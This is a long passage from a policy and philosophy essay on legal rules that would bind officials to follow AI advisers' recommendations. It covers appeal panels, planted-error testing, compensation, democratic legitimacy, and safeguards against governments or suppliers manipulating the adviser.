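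Green's first objection is somewhat too broad. Judges in Dane County did better than their risk score would have alone, and hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, an exception he acknowledges. But his point about blame would hold even if people were good at checking. The better they were, the more easily an agency could insist that they should have caught any particular mistake.

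Green would have agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use crosses no "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision does not need more human discretion than an algorithm can allow for. If the plan relies on human oversight, experiments would have to show that people can do the job, preferably first with members of the public and then with the officials. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

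Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. He might therefore accept a deference rule for checking whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit. Such a rule would be much harder to justify for bail, because he thinks algorithms are suited to pure prediction but not to decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations. A legislature could reply that it already did the balancing when it set the threshold, but that reply covers only the considerations it thought of in advance.

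### Whether the panel becomes the new scapegoat

A deference rule ends the pretence Green objects to. If the statute forbids the judge to depart from the recommendation, the agency cannot say that she should have departed from it. This makes the people who wrote the statute and chose the AI adviser much more visible.

But the agency could now blame the panel for bad outcomes, saying that three experts had been free to overrule the AI, while still advertising the AI's accuracy when things went well. The panel does have the legal power to overrule, which front-line staff lack, but that alone doesn't settle whether it is fair to blame the panel.

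In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that a person can legitimately be responsible for a system's decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without these, she may be a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who is blamed for results she could not affect. When blaming her also protects the system and the people behind it, Elish calls her a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

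Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had the authority to put the ship's error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, and did so without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

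A panel could easily run short of time. In the earlier example, the less accurate adviser's 10,000 decisions led to 675 appeals. If the panel can spend 1,350 hours on them, it has two hours for each. If AI help with drafting appeals then raises the share of correct decisions that people appeal from 5 to 20 per cent, the panel gets 2,100 appeals and has less than 40 minutes for each. It is then much less fair to blame the panel for missing an error, even though its legal power is the same.

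Green's remedy could apply here too. Before the rule took effect, the agency would have to test how many planted errors the panel catches under a realistic workload, publish the result, and ask the legislature to approve the panel and the AI adviser together. If the panel caught only 44 per cent of planted errors, as the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos did, the legislature would know that it was approving a system in which most errors remain uncorrected on appeal.

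### What is lost when the official must comply

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers often add a human to an automated system without deciding what the human is for. They identify nine roles, several of them unrelated to accuracy. The following table applies these roles to a deference rule.

| Role of the human | Official who must comply | Appeal panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Can correct the file only | Yes, in the cases it hears |
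| Take over when the system fails | Only if the law lifts the duty | Can suspend the duty if the law allows, but cannot decide every case itself |
| Give reasons for the decision | Can only pass on the adviser's reasons | Yes, in the cases it hears |
| Respect the person's dignity | Can listen, but cannot act on what she hears | Yes, if it hears the person |
| Answer for the result | Only for her own mistakes | For its own rulings |
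| Show that the state has done something about the risks | Yes, perhaps misleadingly | Yes, perhaps misleadingly |
| Slow the system down | Very little | Only if an appeal suspends the decision |
| Preserve a human job | Yes | A few jobs |
| Connect the system with the people it affects | Yes | Hardly |

When a case is appealed, the panel can take over most of what matters in the official's role. But the great majority of cases are not appealed, and in those nobody with the power to change the result corrects the recommendation or gives reasons for it. The loss is smallest where the official already worked from a file and never met the person. It is larger at a hearing where the defendant speaks, because the official he is pleading with cannot change the result.

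Some people will also mind this loss even if every recommendation is right. But a defendant may find it more degrading to have a judge listen politely and then sign the only order she is allowed to sign than to be told openly that a machine decided and that he may appeal.

### Reasons that somebody can defend

Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI can make this harder. When Dutch officials reviewed childcare claims that the tax authority's model had flagged, nobody told them why the model had given a claim a high risk score, so they could report the score but not defend it.

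A modern adviser could print several pages of reasons, which would help the judge explain the recommendation better, but her own opinion of those reasons would make no difference to the order. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas A. Smith holds that even if the machine's advice is reliably better than the judge's own decision, she must adopt its analysis and not merely sign it. He argues that the person affected has a claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it.

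On Smith's view, a deference rule wrongs even the defendant whose recommendation was correct, unless having the panel available satisfies his claim. It might if the panel decided the case afresh and he could reach it easily, but probably not if it could correct only clear errors. Smith also warns that a system that prepares the record can determine, before any official exercises judgment, which questions come up. A panel that checks only results would miss this effect.

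In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo is more hopeful about what AI could do for public reasoning. He points out that human government is already hard to follow. A recent American revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could translate technical material, reveal the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let courts, Congress and the public search enormous records cheaply.

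He says outsiders need to understand both why the government made a decision and who is responsible for it. To help with both, he proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A big enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to an agency if it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

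Such a dossier would let an agency defend its adviser in general and would partly meet Cofone's demand, but it would not by itself justify the order against one man. The shelter fault affects only 2 per cent of cases, so an adviser with that fault could pass an audit that tolerates an overall error rate of 5 per cent. If a court then deferred to the audit, the man would lose because the system worked well for other people. A deference rule should therefore let a court treat an audit as support for the agency's choice of adviser, but never as settling an individual appeal.

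Agencies also may not want to be understood. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies to Caputo that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Caputo summarises this worry as "scrutability theater" and concedes that agencies need the right incentives. Language models make the problem worse because, as Pasquale (2025) notes in *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, chatbots can simulate a process of reasoning.

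The panel can also partly test whether a stated reason is the real one by rerunning the case with one fact changed. Suppose the adviser recommends detention because of two missed court dates. If it still recommends detention when those are removed from the file, but now cites the man's lack of work, its first explanation was at best incomplete. An agency could run thousands of these tests before an adviser's stated reasons count as reasons in law.

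### Refusing a plainly unlawful recommendation

An AI adviser might recommend detention for an offence that carries only a fine, even though state law forbids detention for such offences. One statute would then require the judge to order detention while another forbade it. A court would probably read the deference rule as covering only recommendations that the law permits, but the statute should state this limit so that judges do not have to guess.

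The exception has to be narrow, because officials can present almost any disagreement as a point of law. If detention must be "reasonable", a judge who thinks the man is harmless can call his detention unreasonable and therefore unlawful. The statute could limit refusal to defects she can identify without weighing evidence. These would include an order against the wrong person, a penalty above the legal maximum, or a reason that openly relies on race, but not a mistaken estimate of risk.

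German law deals with a similar conflict over orders from human superiors. A civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with her immediate superior and then with the next one up. If that second superior confirms the order, she must carry it out, but she is no longer responsible for its lawfulness. She must still refuse if the order would violate human dignity, or if she can recognise that it would require her to commit an offence.

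Under a deference rule, a refusal could go straight to the panel, which would have to answer within a day. Until then, the official would do nothing the law plainly forbids, so the man would stay out of jail. If the panel confirmed the recommendation, the official would sign with the same protection as a German civil servant. The agency should also count refusals. If judges refused 5 per cent of recommendations and the panel upheld hardly any of those refusals, the judges would in effect have regained the power to override recommendations for a day at a time.

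### Emergencies

A hotline worker who hears a child screaming in the background should not have to wait for a panel to overrule the family's low risk score. An emergency exception would let her send someone at once. Because that would be her own choice, she could fairly be asked to explain it and be blamed if it was careless.

The exception could undermine the rule in work where urgency is normal, such as bail, where every hearing decides whether somebody spends that night in jail. One solution is to let the official take only a temporary step that does little harm if it proves mistaken, and to send the case to the panel automatically. A visit to the family would usually qualify, although it is an intrusion. Jailing or releasing a defendant would not, because a night in jail can't be undone and neither can a burglary committed after release, so a bail court would need a panel member on call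 instead.

A government might want a wider exception for a pandemic or a war. It could lift the officials' duty to follow the adviser, which would restore their discretion just when the stakes were highest. Or it could keep the duty and suspend the panel for lack of time, which would make the decisions fully automated. The second option is more dangerous, because an adviser trained on normal conditions is especially likely to go wrong in a crisis, and nobody could overrule it. The statute could prevent this by suspending the duty whenever the panel cannot sit.

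### Compensation with and without fault

Under fault-based liability, the man has to prove that someone was careless, while under strict liability he has to prove only that the system wrongly harmed him. The difference matters especially under a deference rule, which can produce serious mistakes even when everyone has done their job properly.

Suppose a well-tested AI adviser makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 cases, each of which puts someone in jail for a week and does $3,000 of harm. Under fault-based liability, those 50 people receive nothing if nobody was careless, even though the legislature knew some such errors would happen and accepted them for the sake of better decisions overall. Under strict liability, the state pays them a total of $150,000, or $15 for each of the 10,000 cases, and the cost falls on the public that benefits from the system.

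American federal law would make it very difficult to sue over a decision the official had to carry out. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over the acts of an employee who used due care in carrying out a statute. That exclusion would cover an officer who signed a binding recommendation. The Act also excludes claims about discretionary choices, which would probably include the agency's choice of AI system. A rule requiring officials to follow AI recommendations could therefore leave a person with nobody to sue, unless the statute that created the rule also created a right to compensation.

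A 1981 German statute treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of official duty if the state had let the device exercise public power in place of people and the same failure by a person would have been a breach. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the statute down the following year because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass it. The idea suits a deference rule well, since the injured person would not have to show that a person had been careless.

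Strict liability also gives the agency a stronger reason to prevent errors. Suppose it could avoid 30 of the 50 mistakes by spending $60,000 on more accurate addresses. Those mistakes would cost $90,000 in compensation, so the agency would save $30,000 by buying the data. Under fault-based liability, it would save money only if a court were likely to call the failure to buy the data negligent. But this incentive works only if the agency pays the compensation from its own budget and not from the general treasury.

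If the state pays for needless detention but not for burglaries by people it releases, an agency that controls the risk threshold for detention has a reason to set it too high. Suppose needless detention is a quarter as bad as an offence on release, and the agency counts each payment as heavily as the detention itself. It would then detain people only when their risk of offending is above about 33 per cent, rather than 20 per cent. Fixing the threshold in the statute would remove most of this incentive.

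Strict liability also needs a workable definition of a wrong decision, because nobody can find out how a jailed man would have behaved if released. Payment could depend on whether the panel or an auditor finds that the recommendation rested on false data, a system fault or a mistake of law. In the shelter example, all 200 defendants would then qualify, including those who never appealed. A defendant detained on a sound estimate would not qualify, even if he would have returned for trial. The panel should not share a budget with the agency, or it would have a financial reason to find nothing wrong.

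The official should pay nothing unless she broke a duty she still had, for example by falsifying the file. The state could pay the man, then recover the money from the supplier if the model was faulty. Its contract with the supplier would need to provide for this, because ordinary product liability may not be enough. The EU's new rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A man who lost his wages in jail but suffered no injury could not claim under them. If the loss came from the agency's data or the legislature's threshold, the supplier would owe nothing, and the public would bear the cost.

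## Whether binding AI advice can be democratically legitimate

Even if a deference rule produced accurate decisions, survived legal challenges and compensated everyone it harmed, a citizen could still ask what gives an AI adviser the right to settle her case. Philosophers call this the question of legitimacy, meaning whether a government exercises its power rightfully and not merely well. Some judge a procedure only by its results, while others judge it by how it treats people, including whether they can understand and contribute to it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* counts both. Fairness to a witness would not matter if only results counted, so mistreating her to get accurate evidence could be justified. If only procedure counted, a respectful process that usually ends badly could be justified. The case for a deference rule rests mostly on results, and most of the objections concern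 procedure.

### From competence to obedience

The competence principle in the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is a good starting point for the case in favour. Under this principle, a state presumably wrongs people if it takes their life, liberty or property, or badly damages their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan was thinking mainly of ignorant voters, and used the principle to defend epistocracy, or rule by those who know more.

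*Political Machines*, a 2019 article by the independent scholar Fiona McEvoy in the journal Moral Philosophy and Politics, applied the principle to AI. The first four steps below follow her argument, and a deference rule also needs the last two.

1. The state wrongs people if it decides their fate by an incompetent method when a competent one is available.
2. Officials must therefore use the best methods they can reasonably obtain, and not just try hard.
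3. An ethically sound AI adviser demonstrably makes better decisions than they do.
4. Officials must therefore consult it.
5. When officials depart from its advice, they make decisions worse on average.
6. The law should therefore make them follow it unless a panel finds a mistake.

McEvoy wants politicians and civil servants to take the AI's suggestions seriously and test their own opinions against them, but to make the decision themselves. Even this duty begins only once an ethically sound system exists, and in 2019 she thought none did.

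Her second step already requires more than Brennan's principle, which requires competence rather than the best available method. A judge who gets 12 per cent of cases wrong is not incompetent just because an adviser would get 10 per cent wrong. McEvoy fills the gap with a separate duty, which officials either accept when they take the job or owe because governments should promote the general good.

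The fifth step is a factual claim that may hold in some courts but not others. Overrides did harm in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, but in Dane County the judge did better than the risk score would have done alone. Where the claim is false, the competence principle counts against a deference rule, because the rule would replace a better method with a worse one. Even where it is true, the sixth step needs another premise, because an official may have good reason to obey an adviser without anybody having the right to make her do so, or to jail a defendant on its advice.

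### Expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund calls the attempt to skip that premise the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate, he objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics. They discussed giving a panel of economists the power to review majority decisions, an arrangement similar to an appeal panel.

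Estlund argues that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including many who are mistaken about other things. If knowing best were enough, Catholics would be entitled to govern everyone else as long as their beliefs were correct. Reasonable people can reject the claim that economists or graduates make better political decisions. Even after researchers control for race, class, sex and religion, some other trait that comes with education might distort graduates' moral judgement.

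This worry applies directly to an AI adviser. An auditor could check it for bias by race, sex and income, find none, and still miss that it treats people in shelters as having no address. A citizen can reasonably suspect that a fault like this remains.

Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities give orders too, often without knowing better. He argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mainly stops the majority from ordering consumers about. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he added that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test seems close to a circular defence of democracy.

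Caplan is right that majority rule also needs a justification. But it does not require anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser than they are, so people who disagree about who is wise can accept it more easily. An AI adviser has the same advantage over a panel of economists, because it does not rank one group of citizens above another. It loses that advantage if one group builds the adviser and decides what it recommends.

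A claim that an AI has expertise is easier to accept when it is narrow. For example, prosecutors and defence lawyers can check the same records to see whether an AI predicts missed court dates better than judges do, but they have no comparable way to check whether it is better at deciding who deserves to be free.

A supporter of the rule can also avoid the fallacy. Judges have authority because the state appointed them, partly for their knowledge of the law. A legislature could likewise give an adviser's recommendations legal force because they are accurate, and the authority would still be the legislature's. Estlund leaves room for this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he says that bosses can be legitimate but need a better justification than knowing best. Whether the legislature's choice is enough justification depends on how much control the legislature and the public keep.

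### Citizens who cannot follow the decision

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in governing. Such a system can arise without an AI seizing power, and people may still carry out the decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even if the decisions improve.

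Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Books may sit beside kitchenware, and workers need the algorithm's directions to find anything. They know why the system exists and roughly how it works, but none of them could run or check it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could lead to the same situation in public decision-making.

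He thinks taxpayers need to know more than that a system picks out likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though he does not ask them to read the code. This is difficult because of trade and government secrecy, machine-learning methods that even programmers struggle to interpret, and the layering of new software on older software.

The objection has little force against a simple adviser, since a defendant could probably understand Kentucky's points checklist better than a judge's intuition. It has more force against a complex adviser, which may also be more accurate. A legislature could therefore have to choose between greater accuracy and a rule that people can examine. If a simple score makes 600 errors in 10,000 cases and an opaque model makes 500, choosing the simple score would mean 100 more errors. Some legislatures might reasonably accept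 those errors for bail, where the state locks people up, but not for sorting routine tax returns.

Danaher accepts that algorithms can improve results and may reduce officials' unconscious bias, and he does not conclude that governments should reject them. He reports a suggestion by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that privileged majorities may prefer human officials because they can count on those officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher considers human review as one way to preserve participation, but doubts it would be enough without other measures.

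*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be bound by those duties as human rulers are. This may defend the legitimacy of an imagined state run entirely by software, but it is a weaker defence of a deference rule, because the legislature, the agency and the panel all still owe duties to the defendant. They breach those duties if nobody can tell him enough to contest his detention.

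### A judge who can stand behind the decision

A defendant wants to understand his own case more than the system in general. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace judges. He defines the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal requirements such as clear, public rules that officials actually apply. He deliberately chooses the standard AI should be best able to meet, since machines should be good at applying rules consistently.

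Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as often as human judges' opinions did, regardless of how it produced them. Cass Sunstein points out that an algorithm gives identical cases identical answers. Human judges can differ widely. In one American study, one judge admitted 5 per cent of asylum applicants and another admitted 88 per cent, although the cases were assigned to them at random.

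Tasioulas answers that the way a judge reaches a decision matters too. The judge should decide as she does because of the law, rather than add a legal justification later. He describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, so it was often right for a reason unrelated to the animals. He also values answerability, because a human judge commits herself to the law and to a particular decision and can take responsibility for both, which even a losing party may appreciate. The people who designed or bought an AI answer for the system in general, but none of them decided this man's case. Finally, he values reciprocity, meaning that citizens and officials reason about the same rules and recognise each other as able to do so.

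Auditors can use the reruns described earlier to check, in part, for the real causes of a recommendation. Tasioulas's remark that no AI had passed anything like Volokh's test also carries less weight now, because language models followed the law more closely than federal judges did in Posner and Saran's experiments. Answerability is harder to replace. A deference rule keeps a human judge involved, but she cannot commit herself to a decision she was not free to refuse. The panel can commit itself to a decision, but only when someone appeals. In the earlier example, people appealed 675 of 10,000 decisions, so more than 93 per cent would never have their case decided by a person who could commit to the result.

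How much the loss of answerability matters depends on what people get in return. An asylum seeker whose chances vary between 5 and 88 per cent depending on the judge might gladly give up answerability for consistency, but a defendant who would gain only a slightly better forecast might not. Tasioulas accepts that such gains can outweigh the values he defends, and expects the answer to differ between areas of law.

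### Goals that accuracy cannot settle

Two legislators can accept the same forecast of a defendant's risk and still disagree about jailing him, because they differ on how to weigh needless detention against offences committed on release. The forecast's accuracy does not determine which of them is right.

The harms to weigh in a bail decision are obvious, but the right goal is less clear when an AI adviser must recommend which of two rural hospitals to close. Closing the first would raise the average journey to hospital from 20 minutes to 22, but leave a thousand people 90 minutes away. Closing the second would raise the average to 24 minutes, with nobody more than 40 minutes away. An adviser told to minimise average travel time would recommend closing the first. Even if it predicted every journey time correctly, the thousand people could reasonably object to the goal it was given.

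McEvoy recognises that people disagree about which outcome is best. She suggests using simulations to compare what happened with what might have happened, and adds that if it is hard to tell whether the AI chose the best option, it is also hard to tell that it did any meaningful damage. The hospital case shows that this does not follow, because people may disagree about which closure is better overall while knowing exactly who would lose from each.

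The better reply is that elected representatives should choose the goal and leave only the forecasting to the adviser. This works if they can state the goal precisely in advance, as they can with a risk threshold, but not if the statute says only "promote public welfare", because the adviser, or whoever trained it, would then have to decide what that means.

Existing statutes may also express a goal badly because legislators never expected anyone to apply them to the letter. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would focus on serious cases and let minor ones go. An AI that detected and pursued every violation would make the law more severe than Congress intended, even though the text stayed the same. A deference rule would have the same effect if the AI recommended a penalty for every violation.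 The legislature would need to revisit the penalties before making the advice binding.

### Delegation by an elected legislature

The main democratic defence of a deference rule is that an elected legislature can adopt, limit and repeal it. Legislatures already leave binding decisions to unelected people, such as judges and central bankers.

Rost explains why this works for central banks. They publish minutes, their leaders testify to the legislature, and politicians decide who leads them next. Legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is near its target and question the people responsible. If the minutes reveal little, the testimony may still help, and if the testimony is evasive, politicians can appoint someone else.

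Rost worries about an AI so much more capable than its overseers that they cannot judge its work. They could not follow its published reasoning, tell a good answer from a bad one, or know when to replace it, so all the checks would fail together. Rost distinguishes this from secrecy. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* could not examine how COMPAS worked because its developer claimed a trade secret. A legislature could solve that problem by refusing to buy secret systems, but legislation would not help if no human could follow the AI's reasoning.

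A legislature can still readily oversee an AI that advises on bail, whatever its method, by counting missed court dates and new arrests. Rost suggests that the AI's authority might rest on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People must be able to assess the authority's record, but they don't need to understand its reasoning.

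Letting officials override the advice in a random share of cases, as suggested earlier for testing its accuracy, would therefore also serve democracy. Without such a test, voters would have to take it on trust that the AI's judgment is better than the officials'.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws further conditions from how American law controls expert agencies. The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, but the comparison applies more widely. A legislature should delegate for specific purposes with clear guidance, authorise important questions explicitly, and perhaps never delegate some decisions. Courts that cannot judge an agency's technical conclusions can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Public comment brings in knowledge experts lack and makes the process more legitimate.

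The following table applies conditions from Caputo and Rost to two of the advisers discussed earlier.

| Condition | Adviser on bail | Adviser on closing borders |
|---|---|---|
| A clear and limited task | The statute can set the threshold and the permitted factors | Legislators can hardly state the right balance in advance |
| A record that outsiders can judge | Yes, if some cases stay outside the rule | No, because each crisis is nearly unique |
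| True reasons | Auditors can rerun thousands of cases | Auditors can rerun one case, with disputed assumptions |
| Public participation | Comment on the threshold and factors before adoption | Little or none in the time available |
| Power to withdraw | Yes, while trained officials remain | Yes, but perhaps after the damage |

Caputo's examples are more cautious than a deference rule. An AI might work out the risk level at which a company should test its systems thoroughly, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the figure. Under a deference rule, the accountable people approve once, when they adopt the adviser, rather than in each case. That is defensible for thousands of similar decisions, but for a border closure it would mean approving a decision before anyone knew what it was.

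The power to repeal can also weaken in practice. Rost expects successful AI authority to spread. A legislature pleased with its bail adviser might extend it to sentencing and then to parole, each time by a lawful vote, and a crisis might add pressure to go further. After ten years, few officials might still be able to do the work themselves. A rule that expired every five years unless the legislature renewed it would at least force a debate. Rost recalls that Roman dictators could hold office for only six months, and that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, but modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. A deadline helps only if the legislature could realistically let the rule end, which means paying to keep some officials trained to do the work.

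Approval by the legislature also means less to people with little influence over it. Most voters will never face a bail hearing, and some defendants cannot vote, so a majority might accept an error rate for defendants that it would not accept for itself. It is therefore more important that defendants have rights the legislature cannot easily remove, and a panel they can actually reach, than it would be if the AI's mistakes affected everyone.

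### Who appoints the panel

The appeal panel is supposed to provide human control, but voters do not choose its members either. If the members are there because they know best, Estlund's question of why knowing better gives anyone the right to rule applies to them as much as to the AI. The legislature must then supervise two unelected bodies, one of which checks the other.

The panel could still increase democratic control if its job were to hold the adviser to the legislature's instructions. It should be able to find that the adviser used false data, ignored a relevant fact or applied the wrong threshold, but not to replace the threshold with one it prefers. If members thought a 20 per cent risk threshold too strict and released every appellant with a risk below 30 per cent, they would change the law for everyone who appealed. It would be better for them to report their disagreement publicly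 and let the legislature decide.

Caplan's point about tariffs suggests a further distinction between overruling a recommendation to detain, which stops the state from using force, and overruling a recommendation to release, which makes the state use it. The first power is easier to justify to the defendant, although a burglary victim might disagree. A legislature could let any one member of a three-person panel overrule a recommendation to detain but require all three to overrule a recommendation to release, if it accepted more mistaken releases.

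How the panel's members are appointed matters as much as what powers they have. An agency that chose the panel would be choosing the people who check its decisions. A government could fill the panel with allies, and a professional body might favour its own members' interests. Long, staggered terms would limit a government's influence. If nine members each served nine years, with one leaving every year, a government in office for four years would normally appoint only four of them. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could each nominate some members, so that neither side had to trust experts chosen by the other.

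Some panel members could also be ordinary citizens selected by lot. Tasioulas sees the jury as a way to let people who are not legal experts take part in judging. Citizens would probably be less useful for deciding whether a risk is 15 or 25 per cent, but they could judge whether an explanation makes sense to the person affected by the decision. That would also partly meet Danaher's objection.

### Who controls the model

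A government that wants more protesters in jail now has to persuade many judges, some of whom would probably refuse. If judges had to defer to an AI adviser, the government would only have to change the adviser. Suppose the new version added five percentage points to the estimated risk of anyone arrested at a protest. People whose risk was really 16 per cent would then cross the 20 per cent threshold, and every judge would see an ordinary recommendation and have to sign it. A right to refuse plainly unlawful orders would not help, because no single file would look unlawful.

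Rozenshtein thinks AI could give American presidents this kind of control over the whole executive branch. The branch has nearly three million employees, too many for one person to direct, and officials who disagree can delay or quietly resist. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered. He notes that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future. His scenario could happen without a deference rule, but such a rule would remove officials' remaining legal freedom to disagree.

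He suggests that bureaucratic friction, such as delay and expert dissent, may protect people from tyranny. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. It adds that a safe and obedient AI would not solve the problem, since an AI that loyally served the leader of a coup would be catastrophic.

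Officials are not a dependable safeguard, however, as Robodebt showed. They can also delay lawful policies because they dislike them, which is undemocratic. But a government that plans something plainly wrong can never be sure how many officials will refuse. A deference rule removes that uncertainty, which is most important as a check in policing, intelligence and the armed forces, where secrecy already weakens other checks.

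The law would therefore have to make the adviser harder to change than an ordinary policy. The agency could publish each proposed version, and an independent auditor could test it before it took effect. Courts could check automatically that the version they were using was identical to the approved one. Forethought also recommends detailed logs of government AI use, automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, and work on AI that follows the law as well as its instructions. In the protest example, auditors would have to check the risk estimates for protesters separately, because an error affecting such a small group could go unnoticed in an average across all cases.

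Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president could veto such measures, interpret them narrowly or classify the system as secret. The company supplying the system could also alter recommendations in its own interest. Shulman would let rival politicians consult advisers that their own allies had audited, but a court can have only one binding adviser. All the main parties would need enough access to audit that adviser, or those out of power would have little reason to trust it.

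### What people accept

Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which affects whether people obey the law and cooperate with officials. These studies cannot show whether the state has the right to bind people, because people may accept an unjustified rule or reject a justified one.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and above 75 per cent in China. The question was hypothetical, and most respondents had not yet used a modern chatbot. Some may also have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians more than confidence in AI.

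Experiments that describe a particular procedure are more informative. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but that the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. In Starke and Lünich's experiment on decision-making in the European Union, respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of a system combining AI with elected institutions about as highly as those of the existing system, but considered it less democratic. A deference rule falls somewhere between AI alone and the combined system, and neither experiment tested it.

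Acceptance of binding AI advice would depend above all on the people it disappointed. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 American online workers, who voted on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. An AI first interviewed about half of them about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a display of other participants' positions and could hear them describe their experiences. Everyone then learned that they had lost all three votes.

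Among people the AI had not interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though this effect was less certain. The interview made people feel more heard (by 0.51 among those who did not see the display) but did not significantly increase their trust. Among interviewees, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

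That result suggests that an agency that holds a hearing to make people content with a binding recommendation may leave them angrier than a letter would.

The experiment also shows how much perceived legitimacy can differ from justified legitimacy. The votes were simulated, and the researchers chose which participants appeared in the display so that the majority always seemed to oppose the viewer. The display still increased trust. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing a recording of their own interview persuaded them that the profiles were genuine, which was true even though the result had been fixed in advance. An agency could gain the same kind of trust with a courteous appeal panel that almost never changed a decision, so a survey of appellants' satisfaction should always appear beside the panel's record on planted errors.
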